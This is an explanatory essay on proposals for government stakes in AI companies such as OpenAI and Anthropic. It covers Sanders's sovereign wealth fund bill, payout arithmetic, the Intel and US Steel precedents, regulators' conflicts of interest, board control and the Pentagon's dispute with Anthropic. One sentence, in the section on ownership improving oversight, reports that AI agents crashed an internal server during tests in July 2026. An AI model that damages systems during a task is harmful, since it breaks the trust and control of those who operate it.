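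Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by listing the company among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic's framework mentions such funds only as one possible response to extreme unemployment, and the company wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that situation.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the public gets | Who votes the shares | Who receives the returns |
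|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | A stake of unspecified size | Not specified | Every citizen |
| Reported 5% donation | Shareholders of the companies that join | 5% of each company | Not reported | US households, through a fund or personal accounts |
| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of all large AI companies | 50% of every share class | A federal commission | Americans, through payments and public services |
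| Anthropic's capital accounts | Undecided | Investments of unspecified size | Not specified | Account holders |

By June, OpenAI and the government had been in talks for more than a year without producing any terms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The talks were still "conceptual" in July, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. Sanders's bill would have to pass Congress, which was unlikely while Republicans controlled it, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

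### What each American would receive

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. A fund that sold the whole stake and divided the money among 340 million Americans could make a one-time payment of about $125 to each.

Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office. Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion annually, or about 4.9% of the fund. At the same rate, the 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each person about $6 a year.

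| Stake | Change in share prices | Value of the stake | Value per American | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | Fall by half | $21.3 billion | $63 | $3 |
| 5% of OpenAI | None | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI | Rise tenfold | $426 billion | $1,253 | $61 |
| Sanders's fund | Fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $10,300 | $500 |
| Sanders's fund | None | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,000 |
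| Sanders's fund | Rise tenfold | $70 trillion | $206,000 | $10,000 |

The last row is barely conceivable, because the companies would together be worth $140 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $184 per American at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking by December. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its listing, would bring the total to about $405, enough to pay roughly $20 a year. The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?* estimates that 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta would be worth around $800 billion. That is about $2,350 per American, enough to pay $114 a year. The six companies' combined value would have to rise almost ninefold before the stakes could pay $1,000 a year.

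A 5% stake would not make the public "very rich", as Trump predicted it would become if the companies gave something back, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that such a fund is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage AI does. The objection is fair if the fund is meant to replace lost wages, but even $114 a year would help a poor family if it came on top of other support.

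### Turning shares into cash

Fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none, because they prefer to invest the money. If the companies in Sanders's fund paid out 0.5% of their value each year, the fund would collect $35 billion, about $103 per American.

The rest would have to come from selling shares, which would gradually give up the control Sanders wants. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to just under 30% in ten years. The commission could instead use its votes to press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on computers and research. Sanders's bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. It also leaves each year's payout to a further decision by Congress, so the $1,000 is not guaranteed.

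Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, will bear the losses. The Treasury would lose no cash, since it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and a household that relied on $1,000 a year might get $500.

The "one-time" tax would also recur whenever a company issued new shares. If a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the Treasury, raised $20 billion from new investors, it would have to give the Treasury as many free shares as it sold. The company would then be worth $220 billion and the Treasury's half $110 billion, a gain of $10 billion at the expense of the other existing shareholders.

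This would be a heavy burden on companies that raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, and some would borrow more or build less. A start-up would also owe half its shares once its AI revenue passed $200 million. Critics told Columbia Gorge News that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. To discourage this, the bill would tax many companies that moved abroad as if they were still American, but it could do little about new companies that foreigners started elsewhere.

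### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the struggling chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80. The money had already been awarded to Intel but not yet paid. About $5.7 billion was grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States, and $3.2 billion was for a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government therefore needed no new money from Congress, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* points out.

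The government became Intel's largest shareholder but took no board seat and no special right to information. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so in practice the stake gave management a large block of votes that support it. The government also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its contract chipmaking business.

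Axios reported that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by 2 July 2026. If that rise is measured from the price the government paid, its stake was worth about $44 billion, a gain of around $35 billion, or roughly $100 for each American. The government would have to sell the shares to spend that gain. Chip stocks had risen generally, so the gain is poor evidence that government ownership made Intel a better company. But the government had planned to give Intel the money anyway, so taxpayers were plainly better off getting shares for it than getting none.

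OpenAI has no comparable grants for the government to convert. If OpenAI donated shares and the government promised nothing in return, taxpayers could gain money but not lose it. If the government bought shares at the market price, taxpayers would gain only if the shares returned more than the government's cost of borrowing. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that the talks were a prelude to "a giant taxpayer investment in massively unprofitable startup companies".

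### How Alaska and Norway share their oil wealth

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* puts the fund at $91.2 billion at the end of May 2026. The legislature cannot spend the principal. Each year it can draw about 5% of the fund's value, averaged over several years, which it splits between the state budget and dividends to residents. Because politicians decide the split, dividends vary. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

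Norway's fund holds about $2.1 trillion. The state puts its oil and gas revenue into the fund, which invests only abroad and owns small stakes in thousands of companies. The government spends the fund's expected long-run return, about 3% a year after inflation, through the ordinary budget rather than sending cheques to citizens. That comes to around $63 billion a year, or $11,000 per Norwegian.

Alaska's fund is worth about $123,000 per resident, roughly a thousand times what a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth per American. Alaska has only about 740,000 people and has been adding oil revenue to its fund for almost fifty years, whereas OpenAI would give its shares once. A fund holding that stake could therefore copy Alaska's rules and still pay far smaller dividends.

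An AI fund would also be riskier, because all its money would start in one industry. It could sell some shares and diversify, as Alaska and Norway do, but the public would then gain less if AI companies boomed. A good argument for keeping the AI shares is that if AI put many people out of work while making its owners rich, the fund would grow just when people needed it, much like insurance. But if AI companies collapsed and caused a recession, the fund would shrink as unemployment rose.

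Alaska and Norway already had a legal claim to their oil. Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on books, art, code and conversations from all of humanity. This is a reasonable argument for giving the public a share, but it does not justify setting that share at half or giving it only to Americans.

### Would a tax work better?

The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If OpenAI earned $100 billion before tax, the Treasury would collect $21 billion, and a 5% shareholder would have a claim on 5% of the remaining $79 billion, or $3.95 billion. Raising the tax rate from 21% to about 25% would bring in the same amount. By the same arithmetic, a 50% stake would be worth as much to the public as a tax rate of 60.5%.

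A profits tax raises cash without anyone having to sell shares, and it applies to every profitable company, including those that would never donate. But it raises nothing from unprofitable companies, and multinationals can sometimes shift profits to countries with lower rates. Shares, by contrast, have value as soon as investors expect profits, even if those profits are ten years away. A stake is also harder to reverse than a tax, though a later government could sell it cheaply.

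Anthropic notes that the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. If AI shifts income from workers to shareholders, tax revenue will shrink relative to the economy unless the law changes. Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes and levies on AI use among the possible remedies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. A higher capital gains tax would collect money from people who profit from AI shares even while the companies report losses.

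A windfall tax is an extra tax on profits above a normal level. It would collect nothing from a modestly successful AI company and a great deal from one that dominated the economy. A normal level is hard to define for a company that lost money for a decade before making a profit. Investors will also take fewer risks if they expect the government to tax their biggest successes without offsetting their losses.

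*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers voluntarily commit to giving away a share of their profits that rises as those profits grow. It argues that directors could lawfully sign such a commitment because it may win goodwill and costs little today, since very large profits are unlikely.

Suppose a company pledged 20% of any annual profits above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.2 trillion. If it earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $160 billion, or about $19 for each person on Earth. No company has ever come close to that threshold, and the pledge would pay nothing in the many scenarios where AI is very profitable but profits stay below it. It would also need careful drafting to stop the company from moving its profits to a business that never signed. Its main advantage over the stakes under discussion in Washington is that the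 money could go to people in any country.

### Nationalisation, bailouts and the rest of the world

David Sacks fears that government stakes would lead to nationalisation. That is a strong objection to Sanders's bill, which would give a federal commission half the votes in every large AI company, and a much weaker one to a 5% stake on the terms of the government's Intel deal. But a small stake could grow, and the government has other ways to pressure a company it partly owns. Congress could reduce the danger by taking non-voting shares, or by putting the shares into millions of citizens' personal accounts, where no official would control them.

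Senator Elizabeth Warren has warned that taxpayers could end up bailing out AI companies. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if the company failed, and lenders who expected a rescue might lend too freely. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% offer was a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

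Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. The US government could also bail out a company in which it owned no shares, as it did with banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009. If OpenAI were about to fail, worries about its lenders and national security would probably matter more than a stake worth $125 a person. The pressure for a bailout would be much greater if households depended on AI shares for $1,000 a year.

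The accounts, like the other funds, would be only for Americans, although Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the principles behind its proposals as "intended to be global". The money could do far more good abroad. If Sanders's fund gave its $340 billion a year to the poorest tenth of the world's people, who live on less than about $3 a day, each would receive roughly $410 a year, or more than $1 a day.

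A national stake could take money from a charity that is supposed to benefit all of humanity. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5%, the OpenAI Foundation's holding would fall from 26% to 24.7%. At the March valuation, that would shift about $11 billion from the foundation to a fund for Americans. Sanders's bill would cut the foundation's holding to 13%.

Supporters can reply that Congress answers to American voters and has no authority to run a fund for the world. They can also argue that sharing AI's profits with 340 million Americans is better than leaving those profits to a few thousand large shareholders. Other governments can tax AI companies' sales in their own countries or buy shares, as Norway does. But the poorest countries have little AI revenue to tax and little money to invest.

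## Does a government go easier on companies it owns?

US regulators fine government-run power plants and hospitals less often than private ones for breaking clean-air rules. The evidence on companies in which a state only holds shares is thinner and more mixed. A 5% stake in an AI company would give the US government little extra reason to avoid strict rules, because it already collects tax from the company, but a 50% stake would give it a strong one.

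### What a release ban would cost the state

When a regulator delays or bans a model, investors may expect lower profits and pay less for the developer's shares. A state that owns some of those shares then loses money by enforcing its own rule. Quartz reported in July 2026 that Senator Elizabeth Warren worries a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a powerful incentive to go easy on safety regulation. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also opposes government ownership, but for nearly the opposite reason, because he objects to political control of the technology in general.

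Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a ban on releasing its next model cuts its value by 10%, or $100 billion. A state with 5% of the shares loses $5 billion, and a state with 50% loses $50 billion. But the state also loses tax revenue, whether or not it owns shares. Investors value a company by its profits after tax, so at the federal rate of 21%, a $100 billion loss in value means about $127 billion less in profits before tax, of which the Treasury would have collected about $27 billion.

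| | No shares | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on shares | $0 | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Lost tax | $27 billion | $27 billion | $27 billion |
| **Total cost to the state** | **$27 billion** | **$32 billion** | **$77 billion** |

The 50% stake nearly triples the cost of the ban, while the 5% stake raises it by about a fifth, from $27 billion to $32 billion. A government that would drop a safety rule to save $32 billion would probably have been tempted to drop it to save $27 billion.

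Governments also have reasons to go easy that don't depend on their own finances. Data centres bring construction jobs, and many voters own AI shares through their pensions. Rivalry with other countries is another reason, and it led David Sacks to oppose restrictions on American models. These pressures don't always prevail, as when the White House got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

Defenders of government stakes argue that taxpayers should get a return on subsidies, according to Quartz, but this does not address Warren's worry. The comparison with tax addresses it better, at least for a small passive stake, but probably overstates the lost tax. If customers who wanted the banned model bought a rival's instead, the rival would pay tax on its extra profits. The Treasury might then lose almost no tax, while its shares in the first company would still fall in value by $5 billion.

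A state that owned part of only one developer would have a new reason to favour it over the others. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing company io.net, told Axios that a government stake in OpenAI would hurt competition between AI companies. If every leading developer gave the government 5%, as Altman has proposed, officials would have less reason to favour one of them, but they might still favour those developers over a start-up in which the government had no stake.

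Losses on shares are also easier to see than lost tax revenue. A share price can fall the same afternoon a ban is announced and embarrass the officials who announced the investment, but nobody can point to the tax that the ban will cost over the next ten years. Payments to households would add to the pressure. If a rule cut the value of every AI company by 10%, Sanders's fund might have to cut its yearly payment from $1,000 to $900 a person. If a fund held only 5% of OpenAI, the same fall would cost each person about 60 cents a year.

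### Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The largest direct comparison comes from US environmental law. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments ran about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. Public and private facilities in each group do similar work under the same rules, so differences in their records are unlikely to come from differences in the type of work. Konisky and Teodoro also controlled for factors such as a facility's size, its past violations and the income of the surrounding county.

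| Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plant or hospital is a high-priority violator | 20% more likely |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more |
| Water utility's monitoring violations | 29% more |
| Power plant or hospital pays a fine after a violation | 20% less likely |

Some of the gaps are smaller than the percentages suggest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase is only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air comparison to every kind of large facility, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on leniency is narrower than the evidence on violations. Regulators clearly fined public power plants and hospitals less often, but the gaps in other penalties could be due to chance.

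Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern through politics. A private company can often raise prices to pay for cleaner equipment, but a public manager may need politicians to approve the money. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the same public the regulator is meant to protect, and a regulator can't realistically threaten to shut down the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies who can change the law. After losing in court, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, got Congress to exempt its Tellico Dam from the rules that had blocked it.

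Only part of this explanation applies to an AI company in which the state owns a small stake. OpenAI would not need a politician's permission to raise its prices, and a fine would fall almost entirely on private investors. But if the state owned 50%, a $1 billion fine would bring the Treasury $1 billion and reduce the value of its shares by about $500 million.

Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, including 302 of the 346 public power plants, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules. The regulator usually had no financial stake in the facility it regulated, so the study shows that governments can be reluctant to punish one another, which is not quite the same as a government protecting its own investment. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating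 the results as a simple case for privatisation and suggested that stronger incentives and more help with compliance could also work.

### Companies that are partly state-owned

European telephone companies are a closer match for an AI company with a state shareholder, because many had private investors, competitors and a government that still held shares. *Regulation and state ownership* (2005) examined the prices that regulators let these companies charge rivals for connecting calls to their networks between 2000 and 2004. A high price helped the established company at its rivals' expense. The paper found weak evidence that regulators favoured companies with state shareholders, and the effect shrank as regulators became more independent.

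Some research finds that state-owned companies behave better than private ones. *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2018) compared about 4,000 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2014. It counted a company as state-owned if a government was its ultimate owner and controlled at least 25% of the votes. State-owned companies scored about 2.5 points higher than similar private ones on a 0-to-100 scale of environmental performance. The gap was about 4 points in emerging economies, but in developed countries it was too small to distinguish from zero.

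Companies earn these scores for good management practices and could score well while still breaking rules, so the result does not contradict Konisky and Teodoro's. In the published version, which extends the data to 2017, Hsu and colleagues found a larger effect where environmental regulation was weak. This suggests that government ownership can partly make up for missing rules, which might matter for AI in the United States, where Congress has passed no general safety law. But their results for developed countries are a reason not to expect much from government ownership there.

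Studies of air pollution in China disagree even about whether state ownership makes it better or worse. Maurel and Pernet, in *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, found that targets for cutting sulphur dioxide succeeded because of private companies, while industries dominated by state companies responded less. *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* found lower emissions where state companies were more dominant, but only in some provinces.

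The US government faced the same suspicion after it rescued General Motors in 2009 and became its largest shareholder. In 2014, soon after the government sold its last shares, GM recalled about 1.7 million cars, all built before the rescue, because of faulty ignition switches. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that one critic asked Congress to investigate whether public ownership had affected the handling of the defect. The safety regulator had decided against a formal investigation in 2007, before the government owned any GM shares, and again in 2010, while it was a shareholder. Since the regulator made the same decision both times, ownership may not explain the one in 2010.

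Suspicions of bias can do harm even if they are wrong. In a Rasmussen poll reported by The Truth About Cars, 48% of Americans said that owning parts of GM and Chrysler gave the government a conflict of interest in regulating other carmakers, and 25% disagreed. Regulators were investigating Toyota at the time, so even a justified penalty could have looked like help for GM. Quartz suggests that if the US government took a stake in an AI company, allies might ask whether the company was independent, as the US did about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

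### When ownership could improve oversight

An owner can learn things a company would not tell a regulator. A government director on OpenAI's board could have asked why tests continued after agents crashed an internal server in July 2026. But many government stakes, including the one in Intel, do not come with this access.

Public managers may also have less reason to hide a danger, because they do not grow rich when profits rise. But the water utilities are evidence against relying on this, because public utilities committed more monitoring violations than private ones. These violations included failing to test water often enough, report problems quickly or tell the public about them. Managers who own no shares can still have political reasons to avoid bad news.

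The third possible advantage is that a government could order a developer it fully owned to hold back a model, without waiting for a new law. With 5% of the votes, it could only ask, and even with 50% it would have to work through directors who also owe duties to the other shareholders.

Governments seem to have influenced companies they controlled. Hsu and colleagues found that state-owned companies' environmental scores rose about 2.4 points more than private companies' after the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, state-owned companies' scores rose about 2.9 points more than private companies', and 6.2 points more among electricity and other utilities.

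State-owned companies also improved their scores by an extra 3.6 to 4.7 points after their country's government moved left, but showed no clear change after a move right. An election might likewise change how careful a state-controlled AI company is. A statutory safety duty would at least stay in force until the legislature changed it.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

The usual remedy is to give ownership and regulation to different officials. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, recommends this in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, last revised in 2024. It also advises governments to subject state-owned companies to the same laws and courts as private ones, so that competitors and others can challenge favourable treatment. Nobody can enforce these recommendations.

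Separating the regulator from the owner can allow enforcement even when the state owns most of a company. In 2004 gas escaped from a well under Snorre A, a North Sea platform run by Statoil, now called Equinor. The Norwegian state owned more than 70% of the company, but Norway's separate safety authority investigated and published a highly critical report, and prosecutors fined Statoil 80 million kroner. This one case does not show how Norway treats the company in general.

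The US Commerce Department already combines the roles of investor and tester. It received the government's Intel shares, and it houses CAISI, the centre that tested GPT-5.6. If it also took shares in OpenAI, the same secretary would be responsible for the investment and for testing the company's models. Moving the shares to the Treasury would help, but both secretaries would still answer to the president. Even agencies that Congress designed to be independent now have less protection, because Trump ordered them in February 2025 to send their major rules to the White House for review.

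Non-voting shares would do little about lax regulation, because a ban on a model would cost the state just as much as if its shares carried votes. They would stop officials from using votes to interfere in the company, but also from using them for safety.

An independent fund could keep politicians from choosing when to buy or sell shares, and a law might stop the fund's managers from lobbying regulators. But elected officials would still know that strict rules could lower payments to voters. Hsu and colleagues found higher environmental scores where a government owned shares directly but no clear effect where a sovereign wealth fund held them, so distance from politicians may also remove the benefits of ownership. Norway's fund largely avoids the conflict between owning companies and regulating them because it invests only abroad, in companies regulated mostly by other governments. An American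 fund that held shares in American AI companies could not avoid the conflict this way.

Spreading a public fund's money across the whole stock market reduces the government's conflict of interest. Suppose one AI developer makes up 2% of the fund's holdings. If a ban on releasing a model cut the developer's value by 10%, the fund would lose 0.2%. If releasing the model led to a cyberattack that cut the value of every other company by 1%, the fund would lose nearly five times as much. The government would therefore have a financial reason to regulate carefully. But the public would gain much less from an AI boom. If the developer's value rose tenfold, the fund would gain only 18%. Holding only AI companies, even many different ones, would not solve the problem, because loose rules could raise the value of all of them.

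A government that wanted to use its stake could easily get around a rule separating two departments, by replacing their heads or pressing both to cooperate. Broad index funds in citizens' personal accounts would be harder to misuse, because no official would control the shares and taking the accounts back would anger millions of people. But even these accounts would not stop a president from relaxing safety rules to please an AI company. State attorneys general offer better protection against that, because the president cannot dismiss them and their budgets would not depend on federal AI shares. Congress could still remove much of their power by overriding state AI laws, and a 50% federal stake would give it a much larger financial reason to do so.

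## What happens to a company's mission when a state holds shares?

A small state stake would leave control of OpenAI with its foundation, and control of Anthropic with its trust and founders. A state with half the votes could do far more to enforce or distort either company's mission. In 2026 the Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic without owning any shares, but it had to act publicly, and Anthropic could sue.

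### The states that already own shares

Funds owned by foreign governments already hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). MGX and Qatar's sovereign fund joined that round and xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, put $3 billion into the xAI round. Those xAI holdings are now shares in SpaceX, which Musk controls.

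The funds seldom publish how much they invested, but the size of a round sets an upper limit. Investors in the February round, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion, together bought about 7.9% of the company, so GIC must have bought less than that.

Their voting rights are also mostly undisclosed. One exception is the roughly $500 million of Anthropic shares that a company linked to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CNBC reported that those shares carried no votes. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly business partners, so a financial investor such as GIC probably now holds Class A shares, which carry votes. A fund with 1% of Class A would cast about 0.5% of the general vote.

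Anthropic refused to let Saudi investors buy FTX's shares in the company. But in July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo published by WIRED that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He admitted that taking it could enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

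Amodei wanted purely financial investment. He still opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf, because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of the technology's supply chain. He also saw that a shareholder without votes could gain influence, because a company that hopes a fund will invest again finds it harder to refuse the fund's other requests. He proposed that Anthropic take what investment it could get without conditions and refuse any further demands from investors.

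That is a promise about future behaviour, and outsiders have little way to check it. But Anthropic has depended less on any one government's money since its November listing. OpenAI may be more exposed, because it is still raising private money and has agreed to build a large computing site in Abu Dhabi with a local company.

### Who would choose the board?

A US government stake could take several forms. The table assumes that the company issues new shares to the government and that nothing else changes.

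| What the state holds | Who chooses OpenAI's directors | Who chooses Anthropic's directors |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | The foundation | The trust chooses four, the founders three |
| 5% of the company, in ordinary shares | The foundation | The trust chooses four, the founders three |
| 50% of the company, in ordinary shares | The foundation, though the state could help remove some | The trust chooses four, the founders three |
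| Half of every share class | The foundation and the state would have to agree | The trust and the state would have to agree on four, and the state would have half the votes for the other three |
| A golden share | The foundation, unless the share includes a board seat | The trust and founders, unless the share includes a board seat |

Holding half the ordinary shares would give a state little control over Anthropic or OpenAI. At Anthropic, the shares would carry about 30% of the general vote, because the founders' special share always carries 50.1%. At OpenAI, the state would need about 45% of the other investors' votes to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director against the foundation's wishes, and the foundation would still choose the replacement.

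Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would change this by taking half of every share class. Read literally, it would require Anthropic to issue the state one share matching the trust's single share and another matching the founders' single share, giving the state half the votes for all seven board seats. Neither the trust nor the state could then fill any of the trust's four seats without the other's agreement. A deadlock would probably favour the directors already in office, since Delaware directors normally stay until someone replaces them.

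### Golden shares in practice

The US government received a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. The share lets the government appoint one independent director. US Steel also needs the government's consent to:

- reduce the investments that Nippon promised, worth about $11 billion by 2028;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move its legal home abroad;
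- transfer production or jobs out of the United States;
- make a material acquisition of a competing American business;
- close or idle American plants, with some exceptions, or take certain decisions about trade, labour and foreign supplies.

While Donald Trump is president, he or someone he designates holds the power of consent. Afterwards it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The government soon used the share. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company Trump would block this, and US Steel dropped the plan. A veto can therefore keep a company doing something it wants to stop.

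China's government has gained influence over technology companies by taking stakes of about 1%, usually in the subsidiary that holds the important licences. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and filled one of its three board seats. A similar investor in a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company, got a board seat and a veto over some decisions about content. Neither stake explains much of this influence by itself, because a company that depends on the government for permission to operate would listen to an official on its board whatever percentage the state owned.

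European judges have tried to limit how governments use such shares. In 2002 the EU's highest court accepted Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because the vetoes covered only strategic assets, ministers had to act by fixed deadlines and give reasons, and courts could review the decision. On the same day it rejected France's veto over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the veto had no precise criteria. A golden share in an AI company could follow Belgium's approach, for example by letting a state block only a change of mission or a sale of model weights to another government. A general veto over model releases would amount to licensing a single company.

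### Could a state with 5% sue?

Delaware law lets shareholders sue over a public benefit corporation's mission if they own at least 2% of its outstanding shares, so a state with 5% of OpenAI or Anthropic would qualify. Non-voting shares should count too, because the threshold is based on shares rather than votes. A golden share alone would not meet the threshold, but the state could sue if the company ignored one of the state's vetoes.

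A government that sued over a board's decision would face the same deferential judges as any other shareholder, and it would usually need to have owned shares when the board made that decision. Its right to information might be more useful than its right to sue. Delaware law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect minutes and other board papers, so a state that suspected a reckless release could ask for the material the directors had read before approving it.

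Foreign governments have these rights too. Qatar's fund could sue over Anthropic's duty to humanity if it kept $2 million of shares, but an American hospital could not sue over that duty even if an attacker used Claude to shut it down.

### Would a controlling state owe duties to other shareholders?

Under Delaware law, controlling shareholders have a fiduciary duty not to use their control to benefit themselves unfairly at other shareholders' expense. Under a 2025 amendment, a shareholder without a majority counts as a controller only if it holds at least a third of the votes and has real power over the company's management. A state with a 5% stake would fall far short of that threshold, but one with half the votes would probably qualify if it also had that power over management.

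It is much less clear whether anyone could enforce those duties against the US government. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for breaching a controller's duties. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2014, holding that federal law displaced Delaware's rules. A court might decide differently about a stake taken outside an emergency, but investors could not count on it.

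Other shareholders may be safer relying on contract claims. In 2012 the US Treasury changed its agreement with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to take nearly all their profits. In 2023 a jury awarded other shareholders $612 million after finding that the change had violated their reasonable expectations under the terms of their shares. Before accepting a state as a shareholder, investors in an AI company could therefore ask for written limits on what it may do.

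### May directors put humanity before the state?

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, even if one shareholder appointed them. At a public benefit corporation they must weigh shareholders' financial interests, but a government's wish for better surveillance or a diplomatic favour is not a financial interest. A board could refuse such a request if granting it would harm the people the company affects. OpenAI's directors have even clearer grounds to refuse on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission.

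A government could argue that national defence also benefits humanity, or at least the people it protects. The law allows directors to accept that argument but does not require them to, so a board that wants to please the state has wide discretion to do so. However, directors must have the company obey a valid statute or court order, even if it conflicts with the company's mission.

### Can a state rewrite the charter?

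A charter amendment normally needs the board's support and a majority of the votes, so a state with 5% could do little. A state with 50% could block amendments but would need other votes to pass them. At both companies, a mission guardian could protect its own special rights.

Legislatures have more power over a company's mission than shareholders do. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that New Hampshire could not rewrite Dartmouth College's charter, because the charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the right to change their corporation laws, and Delaware's law includes such a clause. Delaware could therefore alter the rules for every public benefit corporation incorporated there without owning any shares, though the constitution still protects some property and contract rights.

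Congress could override Delaware law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Sanders calls his transfer of shares a tax, and taxes don't require compensation. Opponents would call it a taking, and no court has ruled on anything quite like it.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions itself, because it could not see the military's prompts or block a forbidden use.

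*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

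Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and force Anthropic to supply it without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence.

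Anthropic tied its refusal to its mission, arguing that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The threat to its other business was far more serious than the loss of the contract itself, which was easy to give up because $100 million a year was under 1% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate Anthropic had announced that month.

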